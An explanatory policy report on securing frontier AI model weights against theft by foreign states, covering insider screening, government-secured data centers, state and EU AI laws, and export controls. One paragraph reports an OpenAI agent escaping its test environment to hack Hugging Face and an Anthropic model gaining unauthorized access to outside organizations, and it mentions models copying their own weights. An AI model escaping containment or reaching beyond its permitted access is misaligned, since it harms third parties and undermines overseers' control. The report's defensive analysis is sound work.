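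Proposals to restrict foreign staff came before the arrest. After officials floated barring foreign employees from frontier models, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, July 2026) argued that vetting based on individual risk would let developers keep recruiting abroad. In June, Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee urged the Energy Secretary to curb Chinese nationals' access to the national laboratories, which had recorded more than 5,000 visits by them in a year (*Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny*, 2026). Their bill, the GATE Act, covers those government labs, not AI companies.

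The House of Representatives passed a bill to revive the Initiative under another name in September 2024, but the Senate did not. Some lawyers think the Initiative has come back anyway. *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) cites the former prosecutor Robert Fisher, who says that scrutiny of researchers with Chinese links has risen sharply, though most investigations have not led to charges. Fisher defended Gang Chen, so he knows these cases well but isn't a neutral observer.

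### What the law lets an employer do

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by race or national origin, which includes birthplace and ancestry. It covers assignments as well as hiring and firing, so a company that kept Chinese-born engineers away from its model weights could face a claim even if it paid them the same as their colleagues. Title VII does not protect citizenship alone, but an employer may not use citizenship as a pretext for discriminating by national origin.

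The Immigration and Nationality Act separately bans citizenship discrimination in hiring and firing. It protects US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents, but not workers on temporary visas. A developer may therefore refuse to sponsor any visas. But if it sponsored engineers from India and not from China, it would risk a national-origin claim under Title VII.

An employer can ask every applicant whether they may legally work in the United States and whether they will need a visa. It can ask all staff about outside jobs, foreign government contacts and investments in competitors. Asking only employees with Chinese names would be discrimination. Questions about relatives abroad are legally riskier, even when the employer asks everyone, because the answers count mostly against immigrants. An employer that acts on the answers may have to show that they are relevant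 to the job.

The act allows citizenship limits that a law, an executive order or a government contract requires, but companies often read such requirements too broadly. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle claims that its export control checks discriminated against noncitizens. The Justice Department sued SpaceX that year for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum, then dropped the case in 2025. SpaceX had said that export rules limited whom it could hire.

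### When the suspicion comes from the state

These laws still apply when a company acts on a tip from the FBI. Title VII has a national security exception, but it covers only jobs that are subject to formal security requirements under a statute or executive order. Help with vetting under Memorandum 11 probably wouldn't count as such a requirement, since companies can refuse it. A developer that fired someone on an agent's word could therefore have to defend the decision in court without being able to show the evidence for it.

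The employee's position is worse. The Constitution forbids the government to single people out by ancestry without a very strong reason, but an employee who never learns of the tip can't challenge it. Hu found out what the agent had told his university because his case went to trial. Xiaoxing Xi, a Temple University physicist whom prosecutors wrongly charged in 2015, was still trying to sue the government in 2023, when an appeals court revived part of his case. Security clearances would further weaken the constitutional protection, since courts almost never second-guess an agency's decision to refuse one.

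### The security case and the arithmetic

There are good reasons to scrutinize some employees more closely. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, calls insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage. Chinese law obliges China's citizens to assist its intelligence services. Chinese-born Americans are normally exempt because they lose their Chinese citizenship when they naturalize, but the Chinese government can still pressure their families. In 2020, the Justice Department charged eight people over an alleged campaign to force a New Jersey man to return to China, which included flying in his elderly father to pass on threats.

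But very few employees of any background are spies, and that makes screening much less useful than it sounds. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 are foreign agents. It uses a screen that is 95 percent accurate, meaning that it flags 95 percent of agents and clears 95 percent of everyone else. On average, the result is:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5 |
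| Other staff | 249.75 | 4,745.25 | 4,995 |
| Total | 254.5 | 4,745.5 | 5,000 |

On average, the screen flags 254.5 people, of whom 4.75, or 1.9 percent, are agents. About 250 innocent people fall under suspicion, and the screen still has a 23 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of missing at least one of the five agents. For half of the flagged staff to be agents, the screen could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 1,000.

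Real tests are less accurate than this one. In 2003 the National Research Council estimated that if an agency gave polygraphs to 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent employees would also fail.

Nationality is a far weaker screen. If 1,500 of the 5,000 employees were born in China, and we assume in the screen's favor that four of the five agents were among them, only one in 375 people flagged would be an agent. The screen would also miss the fifth agent, who might work for Russia or Saudi Arabia.

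Screening can still be useful despite this arithmetic, depending on what happens to the people flagged. An independent check of equal accuracy would cut the 255 names to about 17, of whom four or five would be agents. It would be reasonable to look discreetly at those people's access logs, but not to dismiss them, since most would still be innocent. The second check would have to use different evidence, because if both count relatives in China against people, the second will mostly flag the same innocent staff.

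### Rules for everyone

A company can also control conduct without guessing who is an agent. It can require two people to approve any copying of weights, limit each engineer's access to what the job needs, and make everyone declare outside work. The clues in the Google and OpenAI cases, such as Ding's uploads and the security footage, had nothing to do with the employee's nationality.

Such controls can't stop people from remembering a research method, and close monitoring intrudes on thousands of staff who have done nothing wrong. They also help little with coercion unless employees are willing to report it. An employee will probably keep quiet about a police visit to their parents in Shanghai if telling the security team means losing their job.

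Rules that apply to everyone can also turn into profiling if a company enforces them selectively. All scientists answered the same questions on the grant forms at issue in the China Initiative, but investigators were selective about whose answers they checked. A developer can check for this problem by comparing how often its security team opens cases on employees of different backgrounds after identical alerts.

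## Should frontier AI run on government-secured sites?

A company that watches its staff closely can still lose a model to someone who tampers with a server before delivery, hides a microphone during construction or breaks into a data center. Governments have long experience defending buildings against other states. The US government is now leasing land at old nuclear sites for AI data centers, including one for OpenAI. So far, the leases seem to offer land and power but little protection against spies.

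### What a protected site adds

Some protections require state powers. Guards at the Energy Department's nuclear sites can carry weapons and make arrests. The government can also close the airspace above a site and bring down drones, which a private company generally can't legally do. The Institute for Progress's *Special Compute Zones* suggests that intelligence agencies could track and guard shipments of hardware, and screen devices before they enter a data center.

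Agencies could also vet construction workers, but that would be a big job. OpenAI says its planned data center in Ohio will create 35,000 construction jobs, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). Clearance investigations for that many people would increase the government's backlog by almost a quarter. Agencies would probably have to limit vetting to those who work on the most sensitive rooms.

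Much of the rest is ordinary construction, which a company can do without the government. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues bases its buildings on SCIFs, the government's rooms for sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that blocks radio signals. The standard bans wireless devices and allows windows only where a safety code requires them. Everyone enters through a pair of interlocking doors, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

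The draft lets the company's own security chief approve the finished site. Government inspectors would be a stronger check, since they don't work for the company and know more about how foreign intelligence services get into such sites.

A fence around a data center does not stop an attacker who logs in from abroad with an engineer's stolen password. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore put researchers in offices, for example in San Francisco, that are on the data center's isolated network and meet the same building rules. This would block such remote logins, but each office would be another place to break into.

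### Leasing land at nuclear sites

In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers. The order included security requirements, which the Institute for Progress considered too weak to stop adversaries from stealing American AI. President Trump revoked it that July in an order on faster permits.

The same month, the Energy Department cut a list of 16 possible sites to four, according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*. At one of them, Idaho National Laboratory, the department planned to choose developers by December 19, 2025. The table covers the other three and Portsmouth, which was added later. Its sources are Axios; the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026); an announcement by the department's nuclear weapons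 agency (NNSA, 2026); and Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

| Site | Developer | Planned data center | Progress by the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, part of Japan's SoftBank | 8 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI, on federal and private land | OpenAI has announced a 10-year lease. First capacity due in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra supplying power | 1.8 gigawatts, in a project costing over $100 billion | Developers chosen in July. Completion due in 2031 |
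| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Amentum chosen in July to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | Two tracts of land offered | Department turned down all proposals for now |

Pounds reported in late August that the department still had to complete and sign its own leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. At Portsmouth, OpenAI rents from SB Energy, which rents the federal part of the land from the department. Any security terms in the federal lease would therefore bind SB Energy, and would apply to OpenAI only if SB Energy passed them on. SoftBank's ownership of SB Energy would also raise the usual questions about foreign control if SB Energy needed a facility clearance.

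### Does a lease bring any protection?

The department offered the four original sites "as is, where is". The tenant designs, builds, runs and eventually dismantles the data center, and the government doesn't promise to buy any computing. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) adds that tenants in Idaho get no federal money through the program and pay rent mainly in cash. Those tenants should expect 6 to 18 months of preparation, one or two years of construction and at least ten years of operation.

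One of the department's aims at Idaho is "secure" computing capacity, and the Savannah River project must pass security evaluations before Amentum gets a lease. But Savannah River is still an active nuclear weapons site, so those evaluations may be meant to protect the government's work from the data center as much as to protect the data center itself. The Paducah announcement promotes the site's land, water, fiber connections and power lines. According to Perkins Coie, the department judges proposals on technology, finances and plans for getting permits.

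None of these descriptions includes guards, staff vetting or warnings about foreign spies for tenants. A signed lease could still provide them, and a data center inside the fence of an active site might benefit from the guards already there. The same may not be true at Paducah and Portsmouth, where the government is cleaning up closed uranium plants.

The main benefit for developers is speed. NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land* says federal land lets them avoid permit battles and local opposition, though Perkins Coie warns that federal environmental reviews still apply.

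The Institute for Progress proposes "special compute zones", where the government would help finance power plants and speed up permits for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. In return, companies would have to invest in defenses against the most sophisticated attackers. This would give them a commercial reason to spend on security, because they would get power sooner. The CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, is a precedent. Applicants had to show how they would protect their manufacturing secrets, and the Commerce Department can take money back from recipients that break the conditions. The Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones* describes a European version, with some zones reserved for highly secured facilities.

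The federal program looks like half of this bargain. The 8-gigawatt Ohio project is easily big enough to qualify as a special compute zone, and the department could have asked for more security before agreeing to lease the land. It could also use a government standard once one is ready. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* summarizes the National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft guidance on the subject.

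### Secure computing for the government itself

Section 4(b) of the White House's Memorandum 11 calls for secure sites for the government's own use. It gives the president's science adviser and budget director until September 3, 2026 to write a roadmap for giving national security agencies enough computing power. The roadmap "should include" new AI computing facilities with "appropriate high security requirements", as well as a test range for national security uses.

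The section doesn't mention SL5 or any other security level, and it doesn't require the officials to publish the roadmap. The facilities also depend on money from Congress. If the government builds them, they could hold copies of company models for agencies to use, but this wouldn't make the developer's own copies any safer.

The same is true of the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program launched in November 2025 to speed up science by combining AI with the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. Memorandum 11 directs the department to extend the program to national security work, including through partnerships with companies, but sets no security standard for the models those companies bring. Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, was already running OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer.

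Partnerships like this can make theft both easier and riskier for the thief, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. Theft becomes easier because data passes between more organizations, some with weaker security. The laboratories keep their nuclear weapons systems on isolated networks, but AI training and shared cloud tools often run in less restricted places. A hacker who can't get into the laboratory can try a partner instead. CSIS cites Silk Typhoon, a group linked to China that has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to reach valuable data.

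If a government-secured site also houses nuclear systems, a state that breaks in to copy a commercial model might appear to be scouting those systems, and Washington might retaliate much harder than it would for ordinary theft. CSIS thinks this could deter some attackers. But relying on this deterrent is questionable, because a misread theft could start a dangerous crisis. A careful thief could also avoid the risk by stealing the same model from the developer's own network.

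CSIS wants the most sensitive data to stay inside the laboratories and everyone who uses the department's proposed science cloud to pass strict identity checks. It also wants the government to designate frontier AI as critical infrastructure, which would give developers better access to threat intelligence and help after an attack.

### A vault, a secure site for running models, and a training site

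Much depends on what the developer wants to do at the site. A vault for storing model weights is the easiest kind of site to build. Two terabytes of weights fit on a single drive, which can stay offline until someone needs it. A vault can protect backups or a model the developer has decided not to use yet, but it doesn't protect the copy researchers are working with.

Running a finished model securely is harder, because questions have to go in and answers have to come out. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 site for this. The design divides the system into parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most critical components behave as intended.

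RAND says companies or agencies could build such a site today with proven technology. In 2024 it wrote that SL5 was not yet possible, and its new claim covers only models that have finished training. Because the site's software stays fixed and few people or networks can connect to it, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. The site is still only a design, and RAND's next step would be a detailed version and a prototype.

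Serving the public from a site like this would defeat one of its best defenses, a tight limit on outgoing data. For example, a service that sends out a billion 5-kilobyte answers a day transmits 5 terabytes daily. An intruder who could hide stolen data in 1 percent of that traffic would get 2 terabytes of weights out in 40 days, rather than the years it would take through a tightly capped link. Customers could also distill the model from its answers, however well the site is guarded.

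Training is the hardest job to isolate, because researchers constantly change the code and bring in new data. Under the draft SL5 standard, they could not write and run code interactively on the machines that hold the weights. They would have to get every program tested and digitally signed before running it there. New training data would go to a separate area for screening, although Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has poisoned.

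Today's chips also have security weaknesses. Some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor, so they could fail if an attacker took over the rest of the machine. Chipmakers don't design these protections to withstand physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues expect better hardware to take years.

A developer could avoid some of this by keeping its strongest model on an isolated network for its own research and selling access to weaker models from ordinary data centers. That would suit a company close to automating its own research. But the company would have to give up income from its best model, at least for a while, and trust that its competitors were doing the same.

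### Money, time and lost speed

Nevo proposes that agencies first study what an SL5 data center requires and whether they could convert an existing site. They would then pay for small prototypes that run models but don't train them. Agencies could use a prototype for sensitive government work or, in an emergency, to secure a model found to be dangerous only after training.

The last stage would be full-scale sites that the government would own and run with private partners, much as it does the national laboratories. Nevo puts the public cost in the tens of billions of dollars, compared with the more than $100 billion that private investors have committed to Paducah alone. It is reasonable to ask why taxpayers should pay when the companies are this rich. The special compute zones partly address this, since companies would pay for much of the security themselves.

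Time may be a bigger constraint than money. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard, wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch it on within six months. That is a long wait if a foreign intelligence service is already trying to steal the model. The task force warns that companies can't add the necessary buildings and hardware at short notice. OpenAI's first capacity in Ohio is due in 2028, so its builders would need to plan for SL5 now if the site is ever to reach it.

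No one has measured how much working at a secured site would slow research. Signing every program and carrying large files between buildings would clearly take time, and a developer in a close race might refuse to use such a site for that reason alone. Nevo responds that the government can develop the tools now without slowing anyone, and decide later whether to use them. This works for research and prototypes, but less well for a full-scale site, where someone has to pay for the shielding years before knowing whether it is needed.

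### One big target, and one powerful landlord

Putting the best models in a few places gives a saboteur fewer places to attack, and keeping fewer copies of the weights reduces the chances to steal them. But the industry is already concentrating its models for commercial reasons, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes an "unprecedented concentration of value" in the data centers that train frontier models. A backup in a distant vault would save the weights if someone destroyed the main site, though replacing the chips could take much longer than restoring the weights.

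Developers may worry most that the government would gain power over them. Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk* cites Tony Irish, a former Interior Department lawyer, who warns that a future administration could turn against data centers as the Trump administration has turned against wind farms. The article adds that no statute sets out what a company is owed if the government cancels its data center lease. A government that owned the building and controlled access to it could go further and lock the developer out or copy its models.

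The US government already has other ways to pressure developers. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models. But a developer can fight an export rule in court while its computers keep running, which is harder if the government has locked it out of the site. Congress could reduce this risk by writing tenants' rights into law, including compensation and a long notice period. Alternatively, the company could own the site, with the government supplying only guards, vetting and inspections. The developer would keep control of its computers, and the government could still withdraw its guards in a dispute.

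## What do AI laws require developers to do to protect model weights?

Unlike the security terms of a federal land lease, AI laws bind developers whether or not they agree to them. California, New York and the European Union (EU) have all passed AI laws that deal with the security of frontier models, but none expressly requires developers to withstand attacks by a capable state. California and New York let each developer decide how much protection to promise. The EU requires "adequate" protection, and its code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying, sets protection against insiders and non-state attackers as the minimum.

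| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | The same, for models they develop, deploy or operate in New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
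| What needs protection | Unreleased model weights | Unreleased model weights | The model and its physical infrastructure |
| Against whom | "Internal or external parties", with no minimum strength | The same | The Act names no attacker. The code's minimum is insiders and non-state groups |
| Who checks | The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General can sue | The European Commission's AI Office |
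| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California's single clause on weights

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the ten topics the framework must address, one of which is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers. The law has no other rule on how to secure these weights.

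The clause covers state threats, since a foreign intelligence service is an external party and a developer's engineer who works for it is an internal one. But a developer can lawfully publish a plan that would stop only criminals, as long as it follows the plan and describes it honestly. It can also weaken the plan later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The reporting rule leaves a bigger gap. A developer must tell California about stolen weights within 15 days, but only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it only for its own research, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that lawmakers narrowed some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

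SB 53's whistleblower protection may do more for security. An engineer responsible for preventing weight theft can tell the Attorney General that the company is ignoring its published security practices, and the company cannot legally retaliate. Without such reports, the Attorney General has little way of knowing. But lawmakers removed contractors from the protection, and the reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026 came through a contractor's access.

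### New York started stricter

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally went further. It required developers' safety plans to include "reasonable" administrative, technical and physical cybersecurity protections, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a summary by the law firm DWT. A court could have ruled under that standard that a developer's defenses were too weak for the threats it faced, including spies.

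That wording is missing from the amended act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has the same clause on weights as California's law, except that developers must describe their practices "in detail". They must report an incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, but a theft of weights still counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers.

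New York gives its regulator more power. The Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. It could probably specify how detailed a security plan must be. Its legal basis for requiring defenses against foreign states would be weaker, because the act requires developers only to describe their practices and follow them.

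The act also requires a large, privately held developer to tell the department who owns 5 percent or more of it. This would reveal a big foreign investor, although the act attaches no consequences to having one.

### The European code, clause by clause

The EU AI Act requires more than a plan. A provider of a model with systemic risk must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for it. The Act doesn't define "adequate", so most of the detail comes from the code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code or by some other means.

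The code's security commitment, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, covers a model from development until the company publishes its weights or securely deletes them. It exempts any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model, but it makes less sense for sabotage, because a backdoor in an exempt model could still harm its users.

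Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to set a "security goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders, non-state outsiders and "other expected threat actors". The code describes the non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. RAND uses a very similar attacker to define SL3, and defines SL5 by a state operation with about a hundred times as many people and a thousand times as much money.

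Measure 6.2 requires the defenses needed to meet that goal, including those in an appendix with five parts:

| Part of the appendix | Examples of the listed measures |
|---|---|
| General security | Multifactor login, email filtering, prompt software updates |
| Unreleased weights | A register of every copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, encryption, confidential computing "as appropriate" |
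| Software with access to weights | Access only for approved people and programs, with a check at least every six months, and limits on the rate of output |
| Insiders | Background checks on people who could reach the weights, training in spotting insider threats, checks for tampering with training data |
| Proof that the defenses work | Red-team exercises, tests of staff integrity, outside security reviews if the company lacks the expertise |

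The appendix pairs every objective with a method, but a signatory may use another method that achieves the same objective. For example, the code lists background checks as a way to keep hostile insiders from getting jobs with access to weights. A company that couldn't legally run them in some country could limit access there instead, but it would have to explain to the AI Office why this worked equally well. Signatories may also phase in their defenses as their models become more capable.

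Most of these measures resemble RAND's SL3 or lower. Confidential computing belongs to SL4, but the code doesn't require hardware limits on outgoing data or anything like SL5's completely isolated network. Its detailed protections are for weights, so they do little to protect research methods, and none is aimed at distillation.

Whether a signatory has to defend against states therefore depends on the phrase "other expected threat actors". A leading developer would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect state attacks. Anthropic, for example, warns investors about state-backed actors. But signatories write their own security goals, and the code doesn't specify how strong a state they must be able to stop. If a company's goal covered only criminals and insiders, the AI Office would have to argue that this left an unacceptable risk. The code does cover an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence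 service, because that person is an insider.

The EU code's reporting rules are much stronger than the American ones. A signatory must report a serious breach involving stolen weights within five days of learning of it, even if no one gets hurt. It must also give the AI Office a report on each model that covers its security goal, its defenses and how far they match outside guidance, such as RAND's security levels. An American company is allowed to leave out anything US national security law forbids it to share, so the AI Office might never learn about defenses that rely on classified help from the NSA.

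### Who signed, and what began in August 2026

By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the commitment on weights. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. (The 180 signatories in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) signed a different code, on transparency about AI-generated content.)

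The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

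The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed two incidents that summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In both cases a developer's model attacked someone else, so the requests are weak evidence of how strictly the office will police defenses against spies. Misbehaving models and weight security do overlap, since the code treats a model that copies its own weights out of storage as an insider threat.

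Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act reaches models before release. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If that reading is right, a developer that kept its best model for its own research might never have a legal duty in Europe to protect it. The code covers development before release, but only for companies that follow it. California's law avoids this problem because it applies as soon as a company starts training a large enough model.

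### A playbook from the NSA

The US bill that deals most directly with theft by states would impose duties on the NSA but not on developers. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) in the House in June 2025, and it went to the Intelligence Committee. The bill had not become law by January 2026, according to AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), nor had the Senate's version by February, according to AGORA's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025). Congress often passes small security bills as part of a larger defense or intelligence bill, so the proposal could become law without either version passing on its own.

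Under the House bill, the NSA's AI Security Center would write an "AI Security Playbook" on defending advanced AI against states and other well-funded attackers. The center would look for weaknesses in models and data centers, and identify the components and research insights that would help an adversary most, according to PolicyRisk's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*. The center would interview developers, visit their sites and give them an unclassified version of the playbook. The Senate's version would have the NSA recommend ways to vet staff, control network access, handle counterintelligence and reduce the threat of theft or sabotage, according to MeriTalk.

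The bill covers research methods and recruitment, which the state laws barely address. It overlaps with the White House's Memorandum 11, which already directs the NSA to help willing developers through the same center. The bill would add a written product and progress reports to Congress, so outsiders could at least find out whether the work was happening. Developers could ignore the advice, but a regulator or court might later use the unclassified playbook to judge whether a company's security was adequate.

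Another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, introduced in the House in 2026, is aimed at attackers. Deterrence could complement security requirements, but it works poorly against a foreign intelligence service that expects to avoid detection.

### Could Washington displace the state laws?

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in 2026 the White House called for preempting state laws that regulate AI development. DWT notes that California's and New York's laws could be prime targets.

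The order can't repeal a state law, so preemption would take an act of Congress or a successful court challenge. Congress has been reluctant to act, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. SB 53 already doesn't apply where it conflicts with federal law or with the terms of a developer's federal contracts. If Congress overrode both state laws without replacing them, state law would no longer require large developers to publish a security plan. Developers selling models in Europe would still have to comply with the AI Act.

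Congress could instead adopt California's rules nationwide. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes this in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It wants federal agencies to be able to set and enforce formal standards based partly on the best existing industry practices.

### Should the law set a standard?

The best argument for disclosure is that nobody knows exactly what a good standard would require. Experts disagree about what would stop a top-priority state operation, and a list of required products could be out of date within a year. Under a disclosure law, companies can try different defenses, and customers and researchers can compare their plans. The law also makes those plans enforceable, which is an improvement on voluntary promises.

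Developers have a legal incentive to keep their security plans vague, because a promise to withstand state hackers is easier to break than a promise of "industry-standard security." California's law applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue and is unlikely to affect a developer's decision about whether to spend $1 billion on a safeguard. In Europe, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is large enough to affect that decision.

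The European code's fixed objectives and flexible methods are a sensible compromise. A stricter version could also specify which attackers developers must defend against. For instance, it could require SL4, which covers standard state operations, once a model reaches a certain capability. Developers would need a transition period, because the latest public assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. A rule that took effect immediately would either stop their work or go unenforced.

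### Does publishing defenses help the attacker?

Both state laws let developers redact their security plans as needed for cybersecurity or national security, because a detailed plan would be useful to a spy. It might reveal which supplier makes the monitoring software, how much data can leave before an alarm goes off, or which attackers the company doesn't expect to stop. Developers must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

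Redaction removes most of the danger, but it can also hide weak security, because a reader can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph describes an excellent defense or none at all. The general outline of a company's security seems safe to publish. A foreign service probably gains little from reading that a company encrypts its weights, and a defense that works only while attackers don't know about it isn't very good. Alarm thresholds and supplier names seem riskier to publish, and the public doesn't need them.

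The code handles this by having companies send the full account to the AI Office and letting them publish a summary. One office then holds descriptions of the defenses at most of the world's leading developers, which makes it an attractive target. The code calls for a "sufficiently secure channel" to deliver the reports, and it is just as important that the office store them securely.

### Can regulators judge security against states?

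A regulator can check fairly easily whether a company encrypts its weights, keeps a register of copies and vets its staff. These checks are worth doing, since ordinary lapses also let state hackers in. The regulator would find it much harder to judge whether the whole system would stop a foreign intelligence service, because that requires knowing how the service operates, and most of this knowledge is classified.

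California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General are not intelligence agencies. New York's department has more experience with cybersecurity, mostly at financial companies. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic risk rules. If so, the evaluation unit would have between two and seven people per company, but they also have to assess risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

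Outside reviewers can supply some of the missing expertise. Huxiu describes an Illinois act that relies on yearly third-party audits, and the European code calls for outside security reviews when a company lacks the skills to do its own. A private auditor may be very good at finding weaknesses, but the company being audited usually pays the fee, and the auditor can only guess at a state's secret methods.

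The NSA could run a more realistic test and tell the regulator only the result, not how its staff got in. This might work well for an American regulator, but the EU's AI Office would have to trust a foreign intelligence agency that wants access to the same models. The developer also might not want either the NSA or the AI Office to know that it had failed.

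## Can export and investment rules keep models out of hostile hands?

State and European AI laws deal with how a developer guards its models. Export controls limit what it may send abroad or show to foreigners, and investment screening limits which foreigners may own part of it. These rules can stop a developer from handing over its technology willingly or carelessly. They also give prosecutors another charge, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, against an insider who smuggles controlled technology out. They can't directly stop theft by a foreign intelligence service, which would ignore the licensing requirements.

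### When weights count as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", roughly the information required to develop, produce or use a product. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that model weights fit the regulations better than anything else about an AI model, because they are the technology itself.

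Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. The bureau keeps a list of sensitive items and decides which destinations require a license for each. Exporters can usually send unlisted items abroad without a license, except to embargoed countries or blacklisted recipients, or for a few forbidden uses, such as foreign military intelligence.

Carrying model weights overseas on a drive is an export, and so is uploading them to a foreign server. The rules exempt data that stays encrypted from end to end, as long as the owner doesn't deliberately store it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup in Norway without exporting anything. But it would have to decrypt the weights to run the model there, and the exemption would no longer apply.

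An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If model weights were on the control list and needed a license for China, a developer in San Francisco would need a license before an engineer with Chinese citizenship and a work visa could open the files. It wouldn't need one for a Chinese-born colleague with a green card, because the rule doesn't treat permanent residents as foreign.

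Chatting with a model is much less clearly an export. The user gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau said that potential access to technology doesn't amount to releasing it. The bureau had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and those opinions are still on its website.

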